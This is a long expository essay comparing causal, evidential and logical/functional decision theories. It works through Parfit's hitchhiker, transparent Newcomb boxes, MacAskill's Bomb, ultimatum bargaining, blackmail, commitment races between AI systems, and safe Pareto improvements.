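The theories differ when the program itself has to decide what to do. As Critch points out, the events through which a program benefits from cooperating happen before it cooperates, since its opponent responds to its code and not to its output. A program that follows CDT therefore treats the opponent's move as fixed and defects, and an opponent that can prove this will defect as well. A program that follows LDT treats the opponent's prediction as depending on its output, which gives it a reason to cooperate. The theorems about FairBot and PrudentBot prove that programs whose rules already specify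 when to cooperate can cooperate with each other safely, but they do not establish that a program should reason as LDT recommends.

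## Keeping commitments without being bound

People who make promises are often in the same position as these programs, because the other side acts first, based on a prediction of what the promiser will do. In standard theory, the remedy is a binding device such as the borrower's collateral. LDT's defenders think an agent can manage without one by working out which policy she would have bound herself to before anything happened, and following it.

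### Parfit's hitchhiker

The usual example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she will then withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal once they arrive, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values her life at $1,000,000. The question is whether the agent should pay once she is safely in the city.

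An agent who follows CDT does not pay, because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. An agent who follows EDT does not pay either, although she would take one box in the original Newcomb's problem. She already knows that she has reached the city, so learning that she had paid would only tell her that she was $1,000 poorer. If these agents can foresee their own reasoning, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will usually leave them behind.

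We can compare the two policies by their expected losses.

- If the agent would pay, the driver takes her 99% of the time, which costs her $1,000, and wrongly leaves her 1% of the time. She expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990.
- If she would not pay, the driver leaves her 99% of the time and otherwise gives her a free ride. She expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000.

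An agent who follows LDT still makes this comparison at the cash machine, and she pays. At these stakes, paying would be the better policy even with a much less perceptive driver, as long as the driver was right more than about 50.03% of the time. If the driver is right 99% of the time, paying is the better policy for any fare up to about $989,900.

These figures, which nobody disputes, are averages over cases in which the driver stops and cases in which the driver doesn't. The agent at the cash machine already knows that the driver stopped, and the dispute is about whether she should still choose by the average.

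### The same problem with transparent boxes

Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 in box A behind after seeing both boxes full. Leaving the $1,000 corresponds to paying the driver, and an empty box B corresponds to being left in the desert. An agent who finds box B empty can take the $1,000 from box A, just as a hitchhiker left in the desert keeps her money.

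| Agent's policy | Prediction | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up the $1,000 | Right | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Give up the $1,000 | Wrong | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Keep the $1,000 | Right | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Keep the $1,000 | Wrong | $0 | $1,001,000 |

Adding $1,001,000 to each figure in the hitchhiker column gives the figure beside it. Adding a constant to every outcome never changes which policy is best, so the two problems are equivalent in terms of expected utility. With a 99% accurate predictor, an agent who would leave the $1,000 expects $990,010, and one who would take it expects $11,000. The difference of $979,010 is the same as in the hitchhiker problem.

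An agent who follows FDT leaves the $1,000 behind even though she can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that she uses the sight of the full box to identify which output of her algorithm she is deciding, namely its output when it observes a full box, rather than to revise her probabilities. When she supposes that this output is "take both", she pictures a situation in which the predictor foresaw it and probably left box B empty, in which case she would never have faced two full boxes.

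Schwarz complains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT sometimes evaluates an act by looking only at situations in which nobody performs it. He is right, and this shows that the theory is evaluating policies here. MacDermott and colleagues found that an ordinary causal graph is enough for this problem, so the hitchhiker and the transparent boxes test only whether an agent should ignore what she has learned when evaluating her options. They do not depend on the disputed links between separate copies of an algorithm.

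Many people think the hitchhiker should pay, but the most common view of the transparent boxes is that the agent should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because one story draws attention to a death in the desert and the other to money in plain sight, and because refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. But this also weakens the hitchhiker case as support for LDT. If people favour paying because they disapprove of betrayal, their judgment is about honesty and is weak evidence of what would best serve an agent who cares only about her survival and her money.

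### Three arguments for paying

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the $1,000 in the transparent box, which apply equally to paying the driver. One appeals to precommitment. Given advance notice, CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves to leave the money. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had done so. Real precommitments require foresight and may cost money to arrange, while an FDT agent gets the benefit without the foresight or the expense.

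A causal decision theorist will agree that the agent has an excellent reason to bind herself in the desert, since doing so would cause the driver to stop, but will deny that she should therefore act as if bound once she reaches the city. Being predictable in the desert helped her, and paying now cannot bring that about. Defenders of LDT reply that the driver was predicting the same reasoning she is now carrying out, so if it ends in refusal, it would probably have ended in refusal when the driver considered it. This argument will persuade only someone who already accepts that the agent should evaluate her reasoning as a whole, including its effects before she arrived.

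Yudkowsky and Soares add that a correct theory of choice should endorse its own use. CDT fails this test because, by its own standard, agents should stop following it before they meet a predictor. Abram Demski, a defender of updateless theories, similarly argues that an agent using CDT or EDT to choose a procedure for later problems would often choose FDT, whereas an agent using FDT would keep it. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to bind her future self and that her future self may rationally want to break free. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they prefer to use the word "rational" only for procedures that our best theory endorses, so the disagreement is partly about how to use the word.

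An agent who follows EDT would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes. If she can see them, she takes both and expects about $11,000. With the blindfold on, she faces the original Newcomb's problem, takes only box B and expects $990,000. The blindfold is therefore worth up to $979,000 to her, as long as the predictor takes it into account. This conflicts with the view, commonly held by economists, that a fully rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, since she can always ignore it. An agent who follows FDT has no use for the blindfold, because she acts the same way whether or not she can see the million.

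This is a serious objection to EDT, but in this problem it doesn't count against CDT. A blindfolded agent who follows CDT still takes both boxes, so she would pay nothing for the blindfold. The economists' principle also has exceptions that do not involve predictors. Suppose two people would like to insure each other against an illness that will strike exactly one of them. If they first learn from a test who will fall ill, the healthy one has no selfish reason to agree, and both have lost the chance to share the risk. Both could reasonably have preferred not to know. So it is not obviously a defect in a theory that its followers sometimes want to avoid information.

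Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the third argument, that agents who follow FDT end up with more utility. FDT agents nearly always find the box full, while CDT and EDT agents nearly always find it empty. They add that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange to have to hide books on the correct decision theory from her in case she came to believe them.

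How glad the parent should be depends on what the parent knows. MacAskill points out that he would hope his daughter follows CDT if he already knows what is in her boxes and the predictor is long dead. A parent who can see the million would want her to take the extra $1,000 as well. Schwarz points out that among agents looking at a full box, those who follow CDT leave with $1,000 more than those who follow FDT. FDT's followers do better only when we count how the theory affects which boxes people get to see. Schwarz agrees that it makes sense for an engineer deciding what sort of agent to build to count this effect, but he does not think it settles which act is rational for someone already in front of the boxes.

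He also describes a case in which he thinks FDT leaves its followers worse off. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he is certain would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have the child. A CDT follower with the same father decides not to have a child and lives happily. Defenders of FDT can answer that this second man does well only because his father did not follow CDT too. Even so, the case shows that acting as if one had made a commitment is different from having had the chance to make one. The hitchhiker had that chance, but the son could not have committed to anything before he was born.

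The hitchhiker may also be able to get home without changing her decision theory. Schwarz suggests designing agents who follow CDT but care about more than themselves. If the hitchhiker would feel worse about cheating the driver than about losing $1,000, CDT recommends paying, and the driver can see that she will. This plausibly explains why many people keep their promises. However, if avoiding cheating is worth only $5,000 to her, she will not pay a $50,000 fare, even though promising and paying it would save her life. LDT recommends paying that fare without requiring any change to her values.

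### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

A person can resolve to keep her promises, but an artificial agent might be able to rewrite its own decision procedure. Soares and Fallenstein argue that if CDT does badly with predictors, an agent that uses it and can rewrite itself would notice the problem but make the wrong repair.

They imagine an agent that follows CDT and will play the bank robbers' game once against a copy of itself.

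1. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. The agent and the copy each have a chance to rewrite themselves.
4. They play.

At step 1, the agent should make itself into a program that cooperates with its copy. This will cause the copy to be a cooperator too, so the agent will get 2 instead of 1. If it doesn't do this at step 1, it won't do it when it has another chance at step 3. Its preferences will be the same, but it will no longer be able to cause the copy to cooperate, because the copy will exist separately and CDT treats the copy's decision as fixed. The agent will therefore see no benefit in becoming a cooperator.

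An agent that follows CDT therefore wants to stop its later self from reconsidering when it can affect fewer things. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that it would rewrite itself to choose, from then on, whatever would have been best given what its choice could cause at the time of the rewriting. Writers on LDT sometimes call the result "son of CDT". This new agent takes one box if the predictor examines it after the rewriting. It takes both if the prediction is based on a scan from before the rewriting, because nothing it did at the time of the rewriting could have affected that scan.

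Soares and Fallenstein argue that this flaw matters even if the agent rewrites itself early and most predictors arrive later, because anyone who has the original source code can create a problem that began before the rewrite. In their example, called retro blackmail, a researcher has obtained the original code of a wealthy artificial agent. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He is cautious and will release it only if he becomes confident that the agent will pay. After he obtains the code, but before he decides, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it can never pay.

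The agent would do well to take that chance, because the researcher could then work out from the original code that the agent would make itself unable to pay, and he would not release the virus. But a CDT agent reasons that the researcher is studying the old code, which its present choice cannot affect. If the code leads him to expect a refusal, the agent is safe whatever it does now. If the code leads him to expect payment, he will release the virus, and the agent will be better off losing $100 million than $150 million. It therefore keeps the ability to pay. If it is sure that the researcher expects payment, it would even spend $49 million to stop someone else from installing the change. Son of CDT reasons the same way about code that predates it, so the first repair does not help.

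An updateless agent that considers only what its policy could cause also gives in. Soares and Fallenstein think the agent needs to treat the old code as another instance of its current reasoning, so that if it decides to make itself unable to pay, the old code decides this too. So the retro blackmail case, unlike the hitchhiker, needs logical counterfactuals, with all the difficulties of defining them. One could instead tell the agent to act as if it had made its commitments before anyone wrote its code. That would work here, because whoever wrote the original code could have caused the researcher's prediction. It would not help with an agent that arose independently, like the alien calculator, because no earlier event caused both.

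The case shows that a programmer who follows CDT and wants an agent to prosper should not give it CDT and expect it to correct itself. Even a causal decision theorist can accept this, because the programmer's choice of code affects every later prediction made from that code. The problem hardly arises for human beings, because nobody has a detailed enough record of how a person used to think. The case does not settle whether agents should resist threats in general.

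### A visible bomb

In the hitchhiker case, LDT requires someone who has just escaped death to pay $1,000. It requires a much greater sacrifice in MacAskill's Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put a bomb in the left box if she predicted that the agent would take the right one, and otherwise put nothing in it. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The agent sees a bomb in the left box and a note from the predictor saying that she expected the agent to take the right one. An agent who takes the left box will slowly burn to death. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

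CDT and EDT both tell her to pay the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT tells her to take the bomb. If her algorithm's output were "left", the predictor's simulation of her would almost certainly have gone left too, so there would have been no bomb and she would have saved $100.

Let *V* be the amount in dollars that she would accept as equivalent to avoiding this death. If her policy is to go left even when she sees a bomb, she expects to lose *V* × 10⁻²⁴. If her policy is to go right when she sees a bomb, she is almost certain to lose $100. Going left is the better policy when

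*V* × 10⁻²⁴ < 100, that is, when *V* < $10²⁶.

This is about a trillion times the yearly output of the world economy, so anyone who judges by the average and puts an ordinary value on her life should adopt the policy of going left. People regularly accept much larger risks of death to save $100. An agent who would not accept even this risk to save $100 should go right according to LDT too.

The original story doesn't specify what the predictor simulated. One commenter on MacAskill's essay observed that the simulated agent may have seen no bomb. In that case, the simulated agent would have gone left, and the real agent's response to a bomb had no influence on the prediction. Even an updateless theory would then recommend going right. *Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as Commitment* removes this ambiguity by specifying that the predictor foresaw what the agent would do on seeing a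 bomb. With that change, the calculation above applies and LDT recommends choosing the bomb.

The recommendation also depends on the agent being extremely confident that the setup is as described. The threshold for *V* is $100 divided by the chance that an agent with the policy of going left will meet a bomb anyway. If she had thought beforehand that there was even a one-in-100,000 chance that the predictor was broken and would leave a bomb regardless, the threshold would be $10 million. No real person could rule out such a malfunction nearly as confidently as the example requires, so in practice few people would die by following LDT.

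That does not answer MacAskill, who objects on principle. Another commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate, because people judge tiny chances of terrible outcomes badly. Suppose the predictor errs 1% of the time. Going left then costs $10 on average and going right costs about $99, so LDT still recommends going left. The advice sounds much less mad, but an agent who sees the fine on the left still knowingly pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100.

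### Guaranteed payoffs

Under MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain what state the world is in, and what each act would bring her, should take the act that brings her the most utility. She has no probabilities to weigh, so he thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy the principle. FDT violates it in the Bomb problem.

LDT also violates the principle in the hitchhiker case. The agent in the city knows she is safe and that paying will leave her $1,000 poorer. Anyone who thinks paying is rational must therefore reject or restrict the principle, and cannot use it against LDT only when LDT's recommendation is gruesome. MacAskill is consistent about this. He favours a version of CDT that evaluates dispositions as well as acts. On that version, it is right to be the kind of person who pays, because of what that disposition causes, but the act of paying is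 still irrational.

Demski replies that a decision problem includes how agents come to be in it. In Bomb, an agent with the policy of going left will almost never see a bomb, and he thinks her policy should be judged by the probabilities that held before she saw one. Complaining about the rare exception, he suggests, is like calling a bet foolish because it lost with odds of a trillion trillion to one in its favour. MacAskill had worried that this standard would require people to ignore their experience. If someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since found that she prefers hummus, then by this standard she should apparently still eat avocado. Demski answers that the best policy by her earlier beliefs was to eat whichever she turned out to like, so she should choose hummus. Updateless agents do act on evidence, and they differ from other agents only when somebody else's behaviour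 depends on how they would respond to it.

The comparison with a lost bet leaves something out. A gambler who has lost usually has no way to get her money back, but the agent in front of the bomb can still take the other box. She is more like a gambler who has lost and could walk out without paying. A commenter described a bet of exactly this kind. A predictor offers two dollars to one on a fair coin, but pays his losses only to people who he predicts would pay theirs. Someone who would pay gains 50 cents on average. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs refuses to pay when she loses, so she can never collect when she wins. (Counterfactual mugging, a well-known puzzle in the literature on updateless theories, is similar except that the agent never agrees to bet.)

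An agent can lose out by following the principle, as in the bet, or by giving it up, as in Bomb. These cases don't settle which loss a rational agent should accept. Schwarz says of a similar case that the better outcome "isn't on the table", so it cannot be relevant to someone deciding now. Defenders respond that this assumes the agent should evaluate her options after the observation, which is the point in dispute. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that once the prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure, one-boxing must be the right choice. But a critic can accept this dependence in Bomb and still ask why it should matter to the agent, who can see that the prediction was wrong. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts.

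### Advice to commit early

*Reframing* offers a way for both sides to keep most of what they want. Everyone agrees that an agent who can bind herself before meeting the driver should do so. She could also commit now, permanently, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. If she succeeds, she will act much as FDT recommends, paying the driver and taking the box with the bomb. The essay treats this as a theory of commitment, separate from the theory of rational choice. It allows that paying in the city may be irrational, and recommends only that people become agents who will pay.

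The essay compares the commitment to telling oneself at night to get up early, which can work even if one does not feel like it in the morning, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether a human commitment could survive the sight of a bomb. It also describes the commitment as a kind of loyalty to one's past self. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a related view, called resolute choice, that it is rational to carry out a plan even when doing so becomes locally harmful. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory tells agents to act as they would have bound themselves to act, and also counts that act as rational. The essay treats dropping that last claim as an advantage, since it is the claim about Bomb that people find hardest to believe.

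This view accounts for a good deal of LDT's appeal. Most of the practical benefit comes from being an agent others can trust, and a causal decision theorist can value that just as highly. But on this view, what the agent should do depends on whether she really committed herself. Suppose a hitchhiker has never thought about decision theory, and the driver has misread her and brought her to the city anyway. She has no resolution to break. The advice to commit early can improve her next journey, but it gives her no reason to pay for this one. In the discussion of Bomb, two commenters similarly thought it could be rational for someone with purely selfish values to go right if she sees the bomb and never made a binding commitment.

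According to LDT, the hitchhiker should pay even if she never resolved to, because the driver was predicting what she would decide, not whether she had already decided it. This separates LDT from advice about commitment. An agent whose resolution is so strong that she cannot reconsider is still bound, by her own psychology instead of by a contract. Under LDT, the hitchhiker could reconsider at the cash machine, with no resolution and no fear of the consequences, and still find a reason to pay. The argument from precommitment cannot supply that reason by itself, because it starts from what she would have done earlier. A causal decision theorist can agree about that but deny that it bears on what she should do now.

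## Bargaining and threats when both sides can commit

An LDT hitchhiker keeps her promise to pay the driver, but this makes her easy to overcharge. She would pay nearly as much as she values her life, so a driver who knows this has no reason to ask for only $1,000. An agent who can commit still has to decide which terms to accept, and the other side may be able to commit too.

### The Ultimatum Game

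Economists study this problem with the Ultimatum Game, which two strangers play once. The proposer offers the responder a share of $10, in whole dollars. If she accepts, they divide the money that way, and if she refuses, both get nothing. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) compares the game to a town with one used car for sale and one buyer. If the car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, any price in between leaves both better off, and they have to divide a gain of $3,000.

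A responder who follows CDT accepts $1, because refusing would leave her $1 poorer. One who follows EDT also accepts. She has already seen the offer, as with the transparent boxes, so refusing would give her no evidence of a better one. A proposer who foresees this offers $1 and keeps $9.

A responder who follows LDT chooses a policy for every possible offer and considers how the proposer will react to that policy. Suppose the proposer follows CDT and can predict her policy. If she refuses anything below $9, the best he can do is offer $9 and keep $1. She gets nearly everything, just as an LDT proposer would against a CDT responder.

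Two LDT agents cannot both get $9, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has derived a solution for them from the theory. He has informally suggested that a responder who thinks $5 each is fair should accept lower offers only some of the time, just rarely enough that the proposer doesn't expect to gain by making them. If she always refused them, a tiny disagreement about what is fair would leave both with nothing, but if she always accepted them, the proposer would never offer $5.

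If the proposer offers $4, he keeps $6 if she accepts. She accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so he expects just under 6 × 5/6, or $5, which is slightly less than he would get by offering $5. She expects about 4 × 5/6, or $3.33. Together they expect about $8.33 of the $10, so the disagreement costs them about $1.67 on average. The same method gives an acceptance rate for every low offer. The table compares these rates with the ones Yudkowsky quotes from an experiment.

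| Offer | Rule accepts just under | Responder expects about | People accepted | Proposer's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | (always accepts) | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 63% | $1.25 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 56% | $0.56 | 20% | $1.80 |

Under the rule, the proposer expects just under $5 from any low offer. People punish very low offers much more harshly than the rule would. Yudkowsky suggests that this might make sense if some responders are pushovers, because proposers would otherwise make low offers in the hope of meeting one. But people who scored well on a test of careful reasoning accepted $4 about 92% of the time, so a proposer earned more from them on average by offering $4 than by offering $5.

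Responders also accept $2 far more readily when they know that the proposer was not allowed to offer more. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that people respond to how the proposer chose, as LDT agents would, and not just to the amount. The result fits LDT better than CDT, but anger at deliberate unfairness would explain it equally well. The subjects could not read each other's algorithms, so the experiments do not show that they were reasoning as LDT recommends.

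### Where the standard of fairness comes from

The rule takes the $5 as given. Yudkowsky gets this figure from the Shapley value. A player's Shapley value is the amount she adds to the group when she joins, averaged over every order in which the players could join. In the Ultimatum Game, whoever joins first adds nothing and whoever joins second adds $10, so each player's average is $5.

The same arithmetic works for other figures. If both players thought the responder deserved $7, she would accept $5 with a probability just under 3/5, and the proposer could not get more than $3 on average by offering her less than $7. Neither would have a reason to abandon this standard.

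If the responder thinks she deserves $7 but the proposer disagrees and offers $5, they make a deal just under 60% of the time and each expects just under $3. She would have done better to think $5 was fair. Yudkowsky argues that nobody gains by inflating their idea of a fair share as long as the others hold to theirs. The proposer has to be firm as well. If he meets a responder who accepts only $9, he should offer it with probability just under 5/9, so that she expects less than $5.

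Yudkowsky therefore compares fairness to a Schelling point, a solution that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. The comparison explains why agents who share a standard would keep it, but not how they came to share it. According to Arbital, nobody can yet derive a standard of fairness from LDT's principles, and doing so may be impossible.

The wasted money may also be hard to avoid. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse, so graded refusal is not efficient, because it loses $1.67. Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining rule can always be efficient while giving the players no reason to lie about their utilities. Yudkowsky proposed graded refusal in response, giving up a little efficiency to remove the reason to lie.

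### Refusing blackmail

Arbital describes a blackmailer and a victim who share a terrible secret. He sets up a mechanism that will publish it, harming them both, unless she sends him 10 bitcoins. Once the mechanism is running, paying is better for her than publication, so under CDT she should pay.

An LDT agent also considers how its policy affects the number of threats it faces. In the retro blackmail case, the researcher demands $100 million, and the virus would cost each side $150 million. Refusing is the better policy if he releases the virus less than two-thirds as often against agents who refuse as against agents who pay. A blackmailer who predicts well will almost never threaten an agent who refuses, because he would lose money. But if he would release the virus whatever he expected the agent to do, the agent could not deter him and should pay.

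The agent need not refuse every time. If it pays with probability *s*, the researcher's expected gain in millions of dollars is

100*s* − 150(1 − *s*)

which is negative when *s* is below 0.6. The agent can therefore pay almost 60% of the time without making the threat profitable. This works only because carrying out the threat is expensive for the researcher. If it cost him nothing, he would gain from any chance of payment, and the agent would have to refuse every time.

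LDT agents can also make threats. In Arbital's example, the Prisoner's Dilemma has a third button that costs both players $100, and a CDT agent moves first. An LDT agent moving second can adopt a policy of defecting if the CDT agent cooperates and pressing the third button otherwise. The CDT agent foresees this and cooperates, and the LDT agent defects against it.

A cleverer opponent can do the same to the LDT agent. He predicts which policy her algorithm will select and presses the third button unless that policy is unconditional cooperation. Under LDT's formula, every other policy leads to disaster, so she surrenders. The simpler blackmailer would have given up if he foresaw a refusal, but this one doesn't. With the bank robbers' payoffs and a loss of 100 for the third button, resisting slightly more than 1% of the time would be enough to leave him worse off than under mutual cooperation.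 But under the formula she still surrenders, because once she takes his program as given, resisting only makes her own outcome worse.

According to Arbital, LDT agents should end up in a "no-blackmail equilibrium", in which they make mutually beneficial deals and ignore destructive threats often enough that nobody profits from making them. This is a conjecture, and Arbital lists deriving it as an open problem. A defender might say that whoever chose the clever opponent's program expected LDT agents to surrender, and would have chosen differently if their policy were to resist. But then an LDT agent's best policy depends on how likely she thought it was, before meeting the opponent, that such programs come from people who respond to her policy.

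### Telling a threat from an offer

To refuse threats, an agent must be able to recognize them. Yudkowsky compares a robot programmed to reject any offer under $9 with a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain. It would be silly to turn down the grain, because refusing it would not increase the yield. But if agents always gave in to simple robots, anybody could get $9 by building one or becoming one. The agent therefore needs to know the robot's history as well as its behaviour, because she should resist it if somebody designed it to make demands and treat it like the field if nobody did.

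One way to tell a threat from an offer is to ask what the side making the demand would do if it were certain the other would refuse. Suppose a photographer asks a celebrity for $1,000 not to publish a picture. If he would otherwise sell it to a newspaper for $800, he is offering her a deal. If no newspaper would pay for it and publishing it would only get him into trouble, he is threatening her. An employer may likewise tell workers that their factory will close unless they accept a pay cut. If the factory is losing money, refusing the cut will not keep it open. If it is profitable, the employer may be bluffing.

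The photographer and the employer know which case they are in and have a reason to hide it. An agent who mistakes a threat for an offer encourages more threats. She may also turn down a deal she wanted because she took it for a threat. Applying the test also requires working out what would have happened if her algorithm had given a different answer, and LDT still lacks a full definition of such logical counterfactuals.

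### Chicken and the race to commit

The standard example of a game in which both sides can make threats is Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. The payoffs below come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
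| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

A player does better by daring if she thinks the other is less than one-sixth likely to dare. The game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria. In each, one player dares and the other swerves, and each player prefers the one in which she dares. If player 1 visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, player 2 gets −9 if he dares and 1 if he swerves, so he swerves and she gets 5. But if both throw out their wheels before seeing the other do it, they crash.

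Kokotajlo (2019) generalized this in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such agents will threaten anyone they expect to give in, and will give in to anyone who has already made a credible threat. Each therefore wants to commit before learning of the other's commitments. The order in which they learn about each other matters, not clock time. Even predicting the other agent can be dangerous, because an agent who foresees a commitment may yield to it. So each has a reason to commit before thinking much.

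He imagines two AI systems that think about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. The first considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The second uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Suppose they are dividing ten units of land, every unit is equally valuable to whoever uses it, and the first system can use at most six. The Nash solution gives them five units each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 3.75 to the first and 6.25 to the second. If each insists on the standard that favours it, they demand 11.25 units in total and go to war, although both were only trying to defend themselves.

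One objection is that intelligent agents would see this coming. Kokotajlo replies that they would have to commit before becoming wise enough to see it. Another objection is that ruinous threats are rare among people. He answers that people can rarely bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might do it by changing its code, and others could then verify the commitment. Some systems might also be too powerful for anyone to retaliate against. He says he is not certain how serious the problem is, and he does not estimate how often such collisions would occur.

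*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research organization, describes how two AI systems could make incompatible demands even without thinking hastily. Each can bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. They could instead promise to withdraw the demand if it turns out to be incompatible with the other's. But if one system expects the other to withdraw, it has a reason to stand firm, so neither may be willing to promise this.

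### Why being updateless is not enough

An updateless agent in this race doesn't have to give in when she learns that somebody else committed first. Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that the difficulty then lies in the beliefs she held beforehand.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the other driver will wait to see what she does and swerve if she has committed to daring, and a 10% chance that he has committed to daring too. If she commits, she expects 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 9, or 3.6. If she waits instead, they both swerve if he has also waited, and only she swerves if he has committed, so she expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1, or 2.8. Committing is therefore her ex ante optimal policy. If he has the same beliefs about her, it is his too, and they crash.

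If these two knew that they shared an algorithm, LDT would have them both swerve and get 3 each, by the same superrational reasoning that leads twins to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But agents with different histories may have different beliefs about who will yield, and LDT doesn't specify which beliefs they should start with.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, since she can learn anything and then react as her past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the problem is deciding which information her actions should depend on. If her policy is to swerve when the other driver has committed, he can exploit it, but if she ignores what he does, she may crash. Which policy is better depends on what she expects other agents to be like, and she has to choose one before she finds out.

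Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. A more intelligent Go player will beat a given human more easily, but will not find it easier to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, cleverer bargainers find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to take a little more for themselves. Soto thinks it unlikely that most very intelligent agents will begin with beliefs that let them avoid these races, but Yudkowsky expects them to coordinate. Neither has a proof, and Soto accepts that the agents people build might have beliefs that make coordination fairly easy.

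### Making collisions less costly

Agents could avoid the collision by agreeing on a standard of fairness in advance, but each would prefer the standard that gives it more, so agreeing on one can be another bargaining problem. Graded refusal allows for disagreement about what is fair. In the land example, the first system thinks the second deserves five units, and the second demands 6.25. The first can accept with a probability just under 5/6.25, or 80%. The second then expects slightly less than five units, and they avoid war about four times out of five.

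In Chicken, suppose one driver thinks a payoff of 3 each is fair and sees that the other has committed to daring. If she swerves with a probability just under 6/7, he expects just under 3 and would have done better not to commit. But she then expects about −0.43, whereas she would get 1 by swerving for certain, so her policy is worthwhile only if it prevents enough commitments. She must also know his payoffs, since a driver who minds crashing less needs a higher chance of a crash to deter him. And he must be able to predict her policy before he commits.

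One commenter on Soto's post proposed that each player write a program that first tries to agree with the other program on the best joint plan. If this fails, the program does as well as it can for its own player while keeping the other player's expected payoff slightly below what its own player considers fair. Soto replied that the other player might go one step further and punish any notion of fairness too far from their own. The proposal works if both sides expect each other to respond to incentives at this level, but a sufficiently stubborn agent could restart the race one level up.

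*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), a more confident reply from 2025, argued that agents can easily resist one another's influence by not simulating each other until they have committed. Within days, its author added a note that he had found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. He still thought his proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster. This is a much weaker claim, because the race may still happen and the proposal would only limit the damage.

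### Safe Pareto improvements

People who cannot agree on who should win may still agree to make losing less terrible. For example, two countries that would otherwise go to war over territory could hold a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Both would be better off without having to settle who deserves it. In 2022 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term "safe Pareto improvement" for a change like this, which leaves nobody worse off no matter how the players would have behaved without it.

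An agreement to toss a coin over who swerves in Chicken is not safe in this sense. If each driver expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects a payoff of 5 without the agreement and only 3 with it, so both will refuse. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an outsider can either let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each. Which is better for them may depend on how they would have played.

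Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how the players can do better when player 2 has a third option, to concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 would never choose this, because swerving is always better for him. But the total payoff of 8 is more than the total of 6 when at least one player swerves, so both could gain if they could arrange to divide it.

They agree to write down "dare" or "swerve" on paper and to let the result determine what they do.

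- If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2 each.
- If only one writes "dare", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays him enough for the one who wrote "dare" to get 5 and the other to get 3.
- If both write "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays him 4, so they get 4 each.

Every payoff in this paper game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the incentives have not changed. It is still best to write "dare" only if the other player is less than one-sixth likely to do so. The players can therefore expect the same choices as before, without having to agree on what those choices would be. No outcome is worse for either player than the corresponding outcome in Chicken.

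The argument assumes that players never choose an option that is always worse for them, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally, is plausible for agents who consider only their payoffs. But a person might behave differently when a crash lowers their payoff by 2 instead of 9, even if the other payoffs have shrunk in proportion. The theorems prove that the improvement is safe if the assumptions hold.

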